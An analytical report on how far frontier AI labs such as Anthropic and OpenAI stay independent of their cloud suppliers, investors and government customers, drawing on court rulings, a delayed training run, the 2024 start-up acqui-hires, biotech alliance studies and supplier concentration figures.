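The San Francisco judge called the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic "illegal and baseless" (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that she found the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising the Pentagon's position in the contract negotiations. If she is right, the government was punishing Anthropic partly for its public statements, and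 an independent lab should be able to decide for itself what to say in public.

The appeals court in Washington accepted in April that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" while it waited for a decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But in September, over Judge Henderson's dissent, the court held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk in its systems, whether the department or its contractors used it there.

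According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it meant. On November 20, with the request apparently still undecided, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case. The full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Until it reverses this one, the second designation keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems despite Anthropic's victory in California.

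#### What Anthropic's refusal is evidence for

Fortune (2026) reported that by June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. But Anthropic's other sales grew so fast that its annualized revenue exceeded $47 billion in May. The company could withstand losing this customer, but not losing its cloud suppliers as well.

Anthropic's share terms may have made its refusal easier, because no supplier had a director who could argue or vote for a compromise. But there is no sign that this decided the matter. OpenAI's largest corporate shareholder had no board seat either, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI said its agreement included similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, so the two labs may have differed more in what wording they trusted than in how freely they could decide.

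Hegseth's broader threat would have been a much harder test because, if a court had enforced it, Amazon and Google would have had to choose between defence work and Anthropic. They never faced that choice, so their public support is evidence only of how they behaved when the law allowed them to keep both customers.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, although its contracts appear to discourage such a delay. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. Amodei announced the delay in an essay on November 30. He said the main reasons were to protect the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend). There had been no incident, and Anthropic would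 extend the delay if necessary, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

Nobody outside Anthropic had publicly demanded this particular delay. Anthropic was under pressure not to delay, since it had bills to pay and new shareholders who expected growth. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length could use up half of a three-month lead over a rival that kept going.

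#### How much it slowed AI development

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded, estimated a much smaller effect on dangerous capabilities. In its model, the delay postpones them by a median of two to three days, which is 5 to 7 percent of six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The figure is small because Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff can still run smaller experiments, improve existing models and find better training methods. They can apply what they learn to the large run, so starting it six weeks late may set capability back by less than six weeks.

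Lifland expects more from another of Amodei's promises. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. Lifland's group estimates that doing this throughout the period in which AI speeds up AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The wait is shorter than the training delay, but it repeats with each new model.

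These are model forecasts with wide uncertainty, and they measure the benefit to the world more than the harm to Anthropic. A delay could lose the company customers while doing little to slow dangerous capabilities.

#### How much it cost Anthropic

Anthropic was still being billed for compute. Excluding SpaceX's charges, its longer-term compute commitments came to $5.2 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors, or about $2.4 billion over six weeks. Anthropic did not waste the whole sum, because most of those chips were serving customers or running other research.

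Anthropic has not disclosed how much capacity it had reserved for the postponed run. If it was a fifth, leaving those chips idle for six weeks would have cost about $480 million. If Anthropic moved them to research half as valuable to it, the loss would be about $240 million. Either sum is small compared with Anthropic's cash reserves.

Staff time is another cost. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make its models more capable to projects that included alignment. Lost sales could cost more than the chips or the staff, depending on how late the finished model arrives and what competitors release in the meantime. Lotz reports that Anthropic has also paused model launches. That could hurt sales sooner, including sales by its cloud distributors, because it holds back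 finished products.

Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given up anything. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders cannot rule this out without the original schedule. The transfer of so many staff makes it less likely, since a company between two routine stages would have little reason to reorganise its teams.

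Anthropic's prospectus also supports Amodei's account. Before trading began on November 19, Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to guard against theft of the model's weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). This is probably the same delay, though the prospectus reportedly gave only the security reason. A prospectus is better evidence than an essay because a company can be sued over false statements in it. Anthropic also disclosed the delay before investors bought the shares.

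#### Whether suppliers had a say

No supplier publicly objected. Amazon and Google had rights to consult with Anthropic's managers when the CMA examined their partnerships in 2024, and if they still have those rights, they may have discussed the plan with Anthropic. But they had little reason to oppose it. Anthropic still owed them its minimum payments. Amazon's investment milestones depend on how much capacity Anthropic takes up, and switching from training to research would not necessarily reduce that. A supplier would lose more if Anthropic cancelled an expansion or withheld a popular model for a year.

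Non-voting shares may have mattered little here, because the delay cost Amazon almost nothing and a board with an Amazon director might well have approved it. The decision is better evidence that a rich lab can delay training despite fixed compute bills than that non-voting shares protect a lab's independence. It is weak evidence about what a lab that is running out of money could do.

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic accepts such costs only some of the time, and that circumstances have sometimes left it little choice. In October, Mowshowitz had interpreted Anthropic's registration statement to mean that it would not slow down on its own. The delay, though short, is an exception to that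 reading.

### What open disputes leave out

A dispute usually becomes public only when both sides think they can win, or when one of them badly misjudges the other. A lab gives way early if it expects to lose, and a supplier in the same position doesn't make the demand. Public cases therefore overrepresent contests between evenly matched sides relative to those in which one side was clearly stronger.

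This can make a lab look much more independent than it is. Suppose a lab considers 100 plans in a year that a supplier might dislike. It drops 20 before mentioning them to anyone, changes nine after a quiet conversation, and openly fights for one and wins. Journalists would report one dispute, which the lab won, although the lab had dropped or changed 29 plans because of the supplier. Reporting can also make a lab look less independent than it is, because a supplier might routinely accept decisions it dislikes without giving reporters a story.

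The published cases are also unusual, since few companies lose and regain a chief executive within a week or are blacklisted by their own government. A supplier's influence over a product feature or release date may work quite differently when no staff revolt or judge is involved. In both OpenAI cases, Microsoft was the lab's only cloud provider, whereas Anthropic had several large suppliers and a lot of money by the time of its disputes. Those differences could explain why Anthropic held its position for longer, regardless of its share terms.

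These cases also didn't involve a supplier with voting shares in the lab, so they can't be used to directly compare investors with and without votes. Internal records would be more useful than another public dispute, but the CMA redacted much of what it found in them.

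## What happened to other AI developers and to biotech firms in the same position

OpenAI and Anthropic are still separate companies, so their disputes offer little evidence of how a lab loses its independence. Three smaller AI developers gave up most of their independence within five months in 2024, when large technology companies hired their founders. Small biotech firms have depended on large drug companies for much longer, and economists have compared the terms of 200 contracts between the two.

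### How three AI start-ups lost their founders

Inflection made a chatbot called Pi, Adept built AI agents for office software, and Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters. All three trained their own models. In each case a technology company hired the founders and many of the researchers, paid for a non-exclusive licence to the start-up's technology, and left the rest of the company in place.

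| | Inflection | Adept | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money raised beforehand | $1.3 billion | $415 million | $193 million |
| Who hired its staff | Microsoft, March 2024 | Amazon, June 2024 | Google, August 2024 |
| Who left | Two co-founders and most of 70 employees | Five co-founders and, reportedly, about two-thirds of employees | Both founders and 30 of about 130 employees |
| Price of the deal | About $650 million | Not announced | $2.7 billion |
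| What investors received | 1.5 times their investment, for at least some of them | Their money back | About 2.5 times the last share price |

The sums raised come from The Express Tribune's *Google signs licencing deal with Character.AI*. Hu and Varghese reported the return to Inflection's investors in *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents*, and Semafor reported the repayment of Adept's investors. The estimate of departures from Adept comes from a letter to US regulators published by the Office of Senator Wyden. For Character.AI, *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* gives the staff numbers and share price, and Fortune (2026) gives the size of the deal.

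#### The cost of compute

Inflection, whose chatbot was free to use, announced in 2023 that it would build a cluster of 22,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. At roughly $30,000 each, the chips would cost $660 million to buy, half of what the company had raised. Adept said that if it had kept training its own large models, it would have had to devote much of its attention to raising money. Reuters reported that Adept had also talked to other companies, including Meta, which decided against a deal.

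Character.AI was already training its models on Google's chips when it discussed an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars from Google in late 2023. After the 2024 deal, it stopped building its own models and switched to open ones such as Meta's Llama 3.1, giving up the first kind of independence, the ability to decide what to train.

There is no sign that a supplier threatened to withhold chips from any of the three. They would probably have struggled just as much if they had bought compute at the same price from a company with no interest in their plans. But compute cost so much that few companies could afford to rescue them, and most of those were cloud companies with their own AI models.

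#### Why shareholders' rights made little difference

Microsoft had invested in both Inflection and Adept, according to Fortune (2024), yet Amazon hired Adept's team. Google hired staff from Character.AI, in which it apparently owned no shares before the deal. So investing in a start-up did not guarantee that the investor would get its staff, and a company could hire them without having invested.

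Venture capital investors can usually veto the sale of a company. Microsoft, Amazon and Google avoided a sale by licensing start-ups' technology and hiring their researchers, who did not need shareholders' permission to resign. A start-up's board could have refused the license or sued over the hiring, but it would still have lost its researchers. According to Silicon UK's *Microsoft Pays Inflection AI $650m After Poaching Staff*, $30 million of Microsoft's payment was for Inflection's promise not to sue over the hiring.

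Non-voting shares would not have prevented any of these deals, because the technology companies did not use votes. Microsoft had used the same kind of job offer in November 2023, when it promised to hire OpenAI's staff.

Senator Wyden wrote a letter urging US authorities to investigate the Adept deal as one of several that "could skirt regulatory scrutiny". Amazon said it had not acquired Adept because it did not want to own Adept's business or technology. In September 2024, the UK's CMA decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team counted as a merger, but cleared the deal because it saw no realistic threat to competition.

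Inflection remained a separate company and switched from serving consumers to serving large businesses, and Adept continued operating with its remaining staff. Neither is now a leading developer of frontier models.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI used money from the Google deal to buy out its investors and give ownership to its employees, according to Grapevine's *Character.ai Shifts Focus to Consumer Products Post $2.7bn Google Deal*. It kept its app and users, and still had to pay to serve them. On October 12, 2026, it filed for bankruptcy protection with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

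Character.AI had already reduced its compute spending, partly by moving to cheaper chips. It spent $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, according to the chief executive's court declaration, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). From January to August 2026 it spent $56.1 million, or about $7.0 million a month, nearly three times what it spent on pay and benefits. Its monthly revenue peaked at $5.3 million, which Landymore (2026) dates to August 2026 in *Other AI Companies Should Be Very Afraid of What Just Happened*.

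Character.AI therefore spent at least $1.32 on compute for each dollar of revenue even in its best month, compared with Anthropic's 58 cents in the third quarter of 2026. But Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month by August, so it would still have lost money if its compute had been free. Part of the remaining cost came from lawsuits by families who said its chatbots had harmed their children. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company told the court that legal costs contributed to its failure but that its business was unsustainable even without them.

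Koebler argues that many AI companies have similar costs, and that OpenAI and Anthropic differ mainly because they have repeatedly raised new money. Character.AI was poorly placed to do the same because its founders had left and it had bought out the investors with the strongest reason to support it.

In December 2026 a newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, won the auction for Character.AI's app, brand and models. It bid more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) put the cash portion at $24.7 million. The investment firm Octave Advisors is behind the buyer, according to Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). Disney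 agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. The court must still approve both deals and has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8.

The two bids total about $52 million, or 2 percent of the price of the Google deal. Two years of losses and lawsuits explain some of that difference, but much of what Google paid for had left with the researchers.

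### Why surviving labs are a biased sample

A comparison of today's independent labs leaves out every lab that lost its independence, so it is hard to tell whether non-voting shares helped the others stay independent.

To judge whether non-voting shares protect labs' independence, an observer needs to know about the labs that disappeared as well as those that survived. Suppose ten independent labs remain in some future year, eight with non-voting investors and two with voting ones. If there were originally ten of each kind, and technology companies absorbed two of the first and eight of the second, that would suggest non-voting shares protect labs well. If 16 labs started with non-voting investors and four with voting ones, half of each group disappeared, and share terms made no difference.

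Inflection, Adept and Character.AI cannot settle the question, because they are well known for losing their founders, and adding them to a list of famous survivors does not show how often labs of each kind fail. Their owners may also have been content with the result, since an investor who is paid 2.5 times the last share price has not obviously been harmed by a supplier's power.

A better study would list labs before anyone knew which would survive, record each investor's rights, and then follow every lab. There are too few frontier labs for such a study, but hundreds of biotech firms have signed research contracts with richer partners.

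### Which rights biotech firms gave up

In a typical biotech alliance, a large drug company pays for a small firm's research in return for rights to the resulting drug. Lerner and Merges (1998), in *The Control of Technology Alliances*, studied 200 alliances from 1980 to 1995. They identified 25 rights that appeared in some contracts, excluding any that appeared in nearly all, and counted how many went to the funding company. These rights included managing clinical trials, marketing the drug, blocking publications and sitting on the small firm's board.

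Biotech firms with more cash tended to give up fewer rights to their partners. The correlation between a firm's cash and the number of rights its partner received was -0.21, where -1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship. Partners with more cash tended to receive more rights, with a correlation of 0.20.

Lerner and Merges's *Supplemental Materials* (1998) estimates the size of this effect with a statistical model of about 180 of the alliances. In the model, a biotech firm with almost no net assets gives its partner about 9.7 of the 25 rights, and each additional $100 million of net assets, in 1995 dollars, reduces that by about 1.1. The model explained only about 5 percent of the variation between contracts, so most of the differences had other causes.

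Stock market conditions mattered less than the firm's own finances. When investors had recently put little money into the industry, biotech firms gave up more of the five rights that Lerner and Merges considered most important for managing an alliance, such as control of clinical trials and manufacturing, but they did not give up significantly more rights overall. This partly supports the prediction that labs concede most when money is scarce.

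#### Shares and board seats

Drug companies that had invested in the biotech firm before the alliance received between 2.1 and 2.6 more rights than other partners, after Lerner and Merges adjusted for differences in finances and patents. That is about twice the effect of $100 million in net assets, but the estimate is so imprecise that it could be due to chance. The study therefore doesn't establish whether owning shares helps a partner get better contract terms.

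Only 38 percent of the partners that received shares in a biotech firm also received a seat on its board. The table shows how often the partners in each group held some of the other rights.

| Right | Partners with shares | Partners with a board seat |
|---|---|---|
| Shelve a project | 90% | 88% |
| Market the product alone | 78% | 76% |
| Manufacture the final product | 70% | 64% |
| Manage clinical trials | 63% | 52% |
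| End the alliance without giving a reason | 31% | 38% |

The groups overlap because nearly all partners with a board seat also had shares. Still, partners with a seat did not generally have more control over the drug. A drug company could obtain the right to run trials or shelve a project without a board seat, just as Microsoft obtained exclusive rights from OpenAI without appointing a director. The comparison does not isolate the effect of voting rights, because the drug companies' shares may have carried those rights in both groups.

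#### Two firms with different bank balances

ALZA, a drug-delivery company, is an example of how much a firm may give up in a crisis. In January 1978 it had little more than $1 million in the bank and was losing $2 million a month. The Swiss drug company Ciba-Geigy rescued it in return for 80 percent of the votes, eight of the 11 board seats, the right to license any ALZA product and a veto over alliances with anyone else.

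Ciba-Geigy had almost every formal right an investor can have, but it depended on ALZA's researchers, who would not do what it wanted. They bypassed Ciba-Geigy's managers or ignored their instructions, and in November 1981 Ciba-Geigy agreed to end the alliance and sell its shares back.

ImmuLogic, which was developing allergy drugs, worried that a partner might drag out negotiations until it ran short of money, so it sold shares to the public in May 1991 before signing an alliance with Marion Merrell Dow that December. ImmuLogic kept an equal say in planning how to market its drugs in the United States. Lerner and Merges attribute the difference between this contract and ALZA's with Ciba-Geigy largely to the firms' finances, although Ciba-Geigy also had reason to doubt ALZA's management.

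A biotech firm could also give up income to keep a right. In negotiations with Eli Lilly, Repligen accepted a lower royalty and kept the right to manufacture the drug they were developing together. OpenAI made similar exchanges when it promised to buy more Azure services from Microsoft and gained the freedom to use other clouds.

### What happened to alliances signed in bad times

Giving up control might not matter much if the partner used it well. In *Do equity financing cycles matter?*, Lerner, Shane and Tsai (2003) examined this using 200 biotech agreements and found that small firms appeared to rely more on alliances when the stock market provided less money.

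*Do Equity Financing Cycles Matter?* (Lerner and Tsai, 2000), the earlier version of the study, reports that agreements did significantly worse than others if the firms signed them when outside money was scarce and gave most of the control to the larger partner. The partners were also disproportionately likely to renegotiate these agreements if the market improved.

Lerner and Tsai explain the result with an economic theory of research contracts. A research firm that controls its project has more reason to work hard on it, so both sides may gain if the firm keeps control. But a firm short of money cannot pay its partner enough to give up control, so the partner ends up with rights that make the project less likely to succeed.

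Another possible explanation is that firms that gave up most of their control in a bad year had weaker drugs to begin with, which might have failed no matter who was in charge. The renegotiations are some evidence against this, because a better stock market would improve a firm's bargaining position but would not by itself improve a weak drug.

OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft followed a similar course: they were exclusive when money was hard to find and loosened once other companies offered it. The biotech evidence makes it less likely that this pattern was unique to the two companies. But the two biotech studies cover the same years and the same number of agreements, and probably share most of their data, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

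### Taking money from a company that could copy you

A start-up that accepts money from a large company in its own industry risks showing its ideas to a competitor. *Swimming with Sharks* (Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt, 2008) examined when start-ups in five US technology industries took that risk over a 25-year period. Start-ups took it when they needed resources that established companies were especially able to provide, namely large sums of money and manufacturing capacity. They were also more willing if they could defend themselves through secrecy or timing. A start-up that waits to take the money has a more developed product, which is harder for the investor to copy.

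Frontier labs fit the first part of this pattern, since a cloud company can provide both money and compute, but they are less able to use the defences. A lab runs its models in its supplier's data centres, and the FTC's staff found that the supplier may also see sensitive business information. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic waited long, either. OpenAI accepted Microsoft's money more than three years before it released ChatGPT, and Anthropic had given Google consultation rights by October 2022, before it released Claude.

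These findings concern which investors start-ups chose, and do not establish how often the investors went on to copy them.

### How far the biotech evidence applies to AI labs

The link between money and bargaining power probably applies to AI labs too, because it does not depend on anything specific to drugs. A lab that can pay its bills for a year can reject a bad offer, as ImmuLogic did. But the estimated size of the effect does not apply to them. In Lerner and Merges's model, a firm with about $840 million in net assets would give up no rights. Anthropic's cash alone is about 300 times that, and it still accepted long minimum commitments.

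Patents can protect a biotech firm's drug for years even after a partner has learned exactly how it works, whereas AI labs rely more on secrecy and on keeping their researchers. But Lerner and Merges found that biotech firms with more patents related to the alliance gave up more rights if they had little money, and fewer if they had plenty. Partners may demand more rights to a valuable technology when its owner cannot afford to refuse.

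AI labs also need their suppliers for longer than biotech firms do. Once regulators approve a drug, its developer no longer has to pay for the trials, and manufacturing can be cheap. Repligen expected to make its drug for less than 15 percent of the sales price. A lab has to keep renting chips, both to serve its customers and to train new models so that those customers stay. Character.AI gave up training its own models and still spent more on compute than it earned. The biotech studies may therefore understate how long a lab depends on its suppliers, even if its products succeed.

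The leading labs are also much harder to take apart than the start-ups of 2024 were. Investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion in February 2026, over 1,100 times what Microsoft paid in the Inflection deal, so few companies could afford to compensate its shareholders. But a high valuation does not keep employees from leaving. OpenAI was already worth tens of billions when most of its staff threatened to join Microsoft.

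## Whether buying from several suppliers reduces dependence

The start-ups that lost their founders in 2024 had few sources of compute they could afford. OpenAI and Anthropic now each buy from more than half a dozen companies, which should make any one of them easier to refuse. How much easier depends mainly on whether the other suppliers could take over its work in time.

### A concentration index for Anthropic

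Economists often measure concentration by squaring each supplier's share of the total and adding up the squares. A lab with one supplier scores 1, and a lab that divides its purchases equally among four scores 0.25. Dividing 1 by the score gives the equivalent number of equal-sized suppliers, which is easier to interpret. The table applies this calculation to Anthropic's minimum commitments to the three hyperscalers.

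| Supplier | Minimum commitment | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | 43.9% | 0.193 |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | 39.8% | 0.159 |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | 16.3% | 0.026 |
| Total | $276.2 billion | 100% | 0.378 |

A score of 0.38 is equivalent to about 2.6 equal-sized suppliers. Adding SpaceXAI's contracts at their maximum of $120.5 billion lowers the score to 0.28 and raises the equivalent number to 3.6.

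The figure of 3.6 overstates how widely Anthropic spreads its spending, because SpaceXAI's contracts last about three years and Amazon's lasts ten. Anthropic's full yearly bill from SpaceXAI is larger than its yearly minimums with the three hyperscalers combined, so by yearly cost it has the equivalent of only 2.8 suppliers. Its recent spending looks similarly concentrated. Sean reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and about half of that apparently went to SpaceX.

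The index also leaves out most of what Anthropic has signed. Sean calculated that the three minimums make up about 31 percent of the $895.4 billion total. The rest includes chips leased from Broadcom and capacity from smaller companies such as Nscale, Lambda and Akamai, all of which would raise the equivalent number. But *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) points out that the prospectus's measures of these commitments overlap, so outsiders cannot recalculate the number by simply adding them up.

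### Whether another supplier could take over

A contract's value is also a poor measure of how many chips are running. Microsoft's contract with Anthropic only began in November 2026, so it would not have helped Anthropic in a dispute that summer. A better index would count working chips and weight them by how fast they run Claude.

Even that index would not account for spare capacity. Suppose a lab has four equal suppliers and all its chips are busy. If one supplier leaves, the lab loses a quarter of its compute, however low its concentration score. To avoid any loss, it would have to keep a quarter of its chips idle in normal times, compared with half if it had two equal suppliers and a tenth if it had ten. Buying from more suppliers therefore reduces the cost of keeping spare chips but doesn't eliminate it.

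Anthropic has not been paying for spare capacity. It told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more demand than it could serve. If its capacity falls short, it has to limit customers' usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer and possibly more expensive compute elsewhere, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*.

Anthropic uses most of its compute for research and training, so it could lose a large supplier and still serve its customers. But the supplier would then have changed what Anthropic trains.

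Replacing lost capacity also takes time. Global Data Center Hub found that Anthropic arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. SpaceXAI, however, will soon be able to withdraw on 90 days' notice. If it gave notice at the start of January 2027, Anthropic would lose the first chips in early April. Capacity that Anthropic ordered on the day of the notice would arrive between January and July 2028, nine to 15 months after the losses began. Anthropic could fill some of the gap with capacity it has already ordered, though it presumably has other plans for that.

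### Moving work between kinds of chip

Anthropic runs Claude on four families of chips: NVIDIA's and AMD's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Moving a model between families is harder than moving it between data centres that use the same chips.

#### Software

Most AI programmers write models in a general framework, such as PyTorch or JAX, and other software translates them into instructions for the chip. That software is CUDA for NVIDIA's chips, XLA for Google's and Neuron for Amazon's. A model will usually run on a different kind of chip after moderate work, but often slowly. To recover the speed, engineers rewrite the kernels, the short programs that do most of the arithmetic, because a kernel that suits the memory and processors of a GPU may be useless on a TPU.

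The cost of this work depends little on how many chips the lab rents. Suppose a team of specialists costs $100 million a year, and without it a model would run 10 percent slower on the new chips. A lab that spends $20 billion a year on those chips would lose $2 billion worth of computing without the team, which is 20 times what the team costs. A start-up that spends $20 million would lose only $2 million, so it couldn't justify the team. This helps explain why the largest labs can afford to use several kinds of chip and most start-ups can't.

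#### Numerical behaviour

Chips round numbers to save time and memory, and they don't all round the same way or add numbers in the same order. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds the first 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. The same happens with the second 4, so the answer is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

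Such differences are usually harmless in a language model, but they can change the next word it produces. They can also build up over millions of training steps, so a lab would want to test carefully before moving a half-finished training run.

Anthropic described a failure of this kind in September 2025, in a public account of three faults that had made Claude's answers worse. On Google's TPUs, the software ran some of the steps for choosing a word at higher precision than others. The steps then gave different results for which word was most likely, and the software sometimes dropped that word altogether. Anthropic switched to an exact calculation that was slightly less efficient. It had also had trouble finding the cause, partly because the three faults produced different symptoms on different kinds of chip.

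#### Networks and staff

The largest models don't fit on one chip, so labs split them across many chips that constantly exchange results. In the 2025 generation, NVIDIA's standard rack closely connected 72 GPUs, while Google could join more than 9,000 TPUs in one network. Splitting a model in a way that suits one design may leave chips in the other idle while data arrives. Engineers also have to learn each system's tools and faults, and few people a lab could hire already know Trainium well.

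#### What the ability to switch costs

Anthropic has built a system that assigns each piece of work to a suitable chip and cloud. It took "years of significant investment to build", according to the prospectus, and Forlini reports that it lowers Anthropic's costs as well as its dependence on any one supplier. Anthropic hasn't said how much the system cost to build, so it is hard to know whether the savings alone would have justified it.

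Buying from several suppliers probably helps most with serving customers. One user's request doesn't depend on another's, so Anthropic can send it to whichever chips are free. But a large training run needs a great many connected chips at one or a few sites for months. A lab could therefore move its customers' requests to another supplier within days and still depend on one supplier to train its next model.

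Moving between clouds can be slow. OpenAI apparently took at least 17 months to move to Microsoft's cloud, though no dispute was forcing it to hurry.

### Suppliers that share the same chips

Some of Anthropic's suppliers provide the same kinds of chips. SpaceXAI's capacity runs on NVIDIA chips, as Zinner notes, and Microsoft's contract is also for NVIDIA systems. Broadcom helps Google turn its TPU designs into finished chips, so leasing TPUs through Broadcom gives Anthropic another supplier but not a new kind of chip. The amounts leased could be very large. 22V Research (2026) understood from Broadcom's September conference call that Anthropic would need five gigawatts in 2027 and ten in 2028.

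The table shows the equivalent number of suppliers, recalculated at three levels of the supply chain. It assumes that Google provides only TPUs and Amazon only Trainium, which is roughly right but may not be exact. The last column adds the roughly $160 billion of TPUs through Broadcom given in Anthropic's draft prospectus.

| What counts as one supplier | Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI | The same four and Broadcom |
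|---|---|---|
| Company that signs the contract | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| Company that designs the chip | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Company that manufactures the chip | About 1 | About 1 |

Adding Broadcom gives Anthropic another supplier but makes it more dependent on TPUs. A serious fault in the chips, or a decision by Google to limit who may use them, would affect more of Anthropic's compute than before.

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures the leading chips that NVIDIA, Google, Amazon and AMD design. TSMC relies on ASML of the Netherlands for the machines that print the finest patterns on its chips. The fast memory that sits beside each processor comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) treats such companies as "upstream" of the labs and defines a chokepoint as a point where a few of them control the flow of something. A shock at a chokepoint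 can spread to everyone downstream.

TSMC, the chipmaker that every cloud depends on, threatens a lab's independence less directly than a powerful cloud company does. It bought shares in Anthropic at the public offering, but it doesn't sell AI models and has little obvious reason to care when Anthropic releases one. If TSMC cannot make enough chips, however, every cloud runs short at the same time, and a lab can no longer credibly threaten to switch to another.

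Suppose, for example, that each of three suppliers has a 10 percent chance of running badly short in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, all three will run short together once in 1,000 years. If half of each supplier's risk comes from a manufacturer they share, this will happen about once in 20 years, even though the concentration index is the same.

Anthropic's cloud suppliers also have similar interests. All $276.2 billion of the minimum commitments will go to companies that own Anthropic shares and sell competing models. With SpaceXAI included, investors still receive about 70 percent of the total. These investors compete fiercely, and one would probably take business that another had lost. That competition protects Anthropic in, say, a price dispute with Amazon, but it would help less in a dispute over an AI law that all three investors disliked.

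### OpenAI's suppliers

OpenAI has signed compute contracts with a total face value of $730.4 billion, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026). The tally includes sums that are only upper limits, and most of the cancellation terms are unknown. The first three sums in the table come from this tally and the rest from company announcements, some of them more than a year old.

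| Supplier | What OpenAI has agreed to buy |
|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion of cloud services |
| Microsoft | $250 billion of cloud services |
| Amazon | $138 billion of cloud services |
| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion of cloud services (September 2025) |
| Cerebras | More than $10 billion of capacity on its own chips (January 2026) |
| AMD | Six gigawatts of GPUs, price not announced (October 2025) |
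| Broadcom | Ten gigawatts of chips that OpenAI designs, price not announced (October 2025) |
| Google | Cloud services, amount not announced |

Based on AIStockWire's total, these contracts are spread as widely as if they were split equally among about 3.1 suppliers. That is a wider spread than the 2.6 for Anthropic's minimum commitments, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the Anthropic figure counts only sums the company must pay.

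OpenAI's spending appears more concentrated in its accounts than in its contracts. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, Microsoft received about 81 percent of what OpenAI spent on delivering its products in one set of accounts, and close to half of its $34 billion in total costs. Some of this may have been Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue rather than payment for compute. If all of it had been for compute, the equivalent number of suppliers would have been about 1.5, half what the contracts suggest.

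Both figures can be right, because the contracts cover compute that OpenAI expects to use, while the accounts cover compute it has already used. OpenAI gained the right to buy compute from any supplier only in October 2025, and data centres take years to build. Its dependence on Microsoft should fall as Oracle and Amazon deliver compute. If they are late, OpenAI will continue to depend on Microsoft despite its contracts with other suppliers.

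AMD's deal with OpenAI is unusual because it lets the customer gain a stake in the supplier, whereas Amazon, as a supplier, holds a stake in Anthropic. OpenAI can acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, if it buys the chips and AMD's share price rises far enough. As a shareholder, OpenAI would recover a little of the extra cost if AMD raised its chip prices, but AMD gains nothing from OpenAI's profits.

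### Building their own data centres and chips

Labs could avoid some of these problems by renting less from cloud companies. Anthropic's programme of dedicated data centres, Anthropic Direct, opened its first site in 2026. Fluidstack develops and operates data centres for the programme. Anthropic secures the building early and chooses most of the chips later. Global Data Center Hub argues that because Anthropic can run its models on four kinds of chip, a building it leases today can take whichever chips are available when construction ends. Cloud contracts usually don't give customers that choice.

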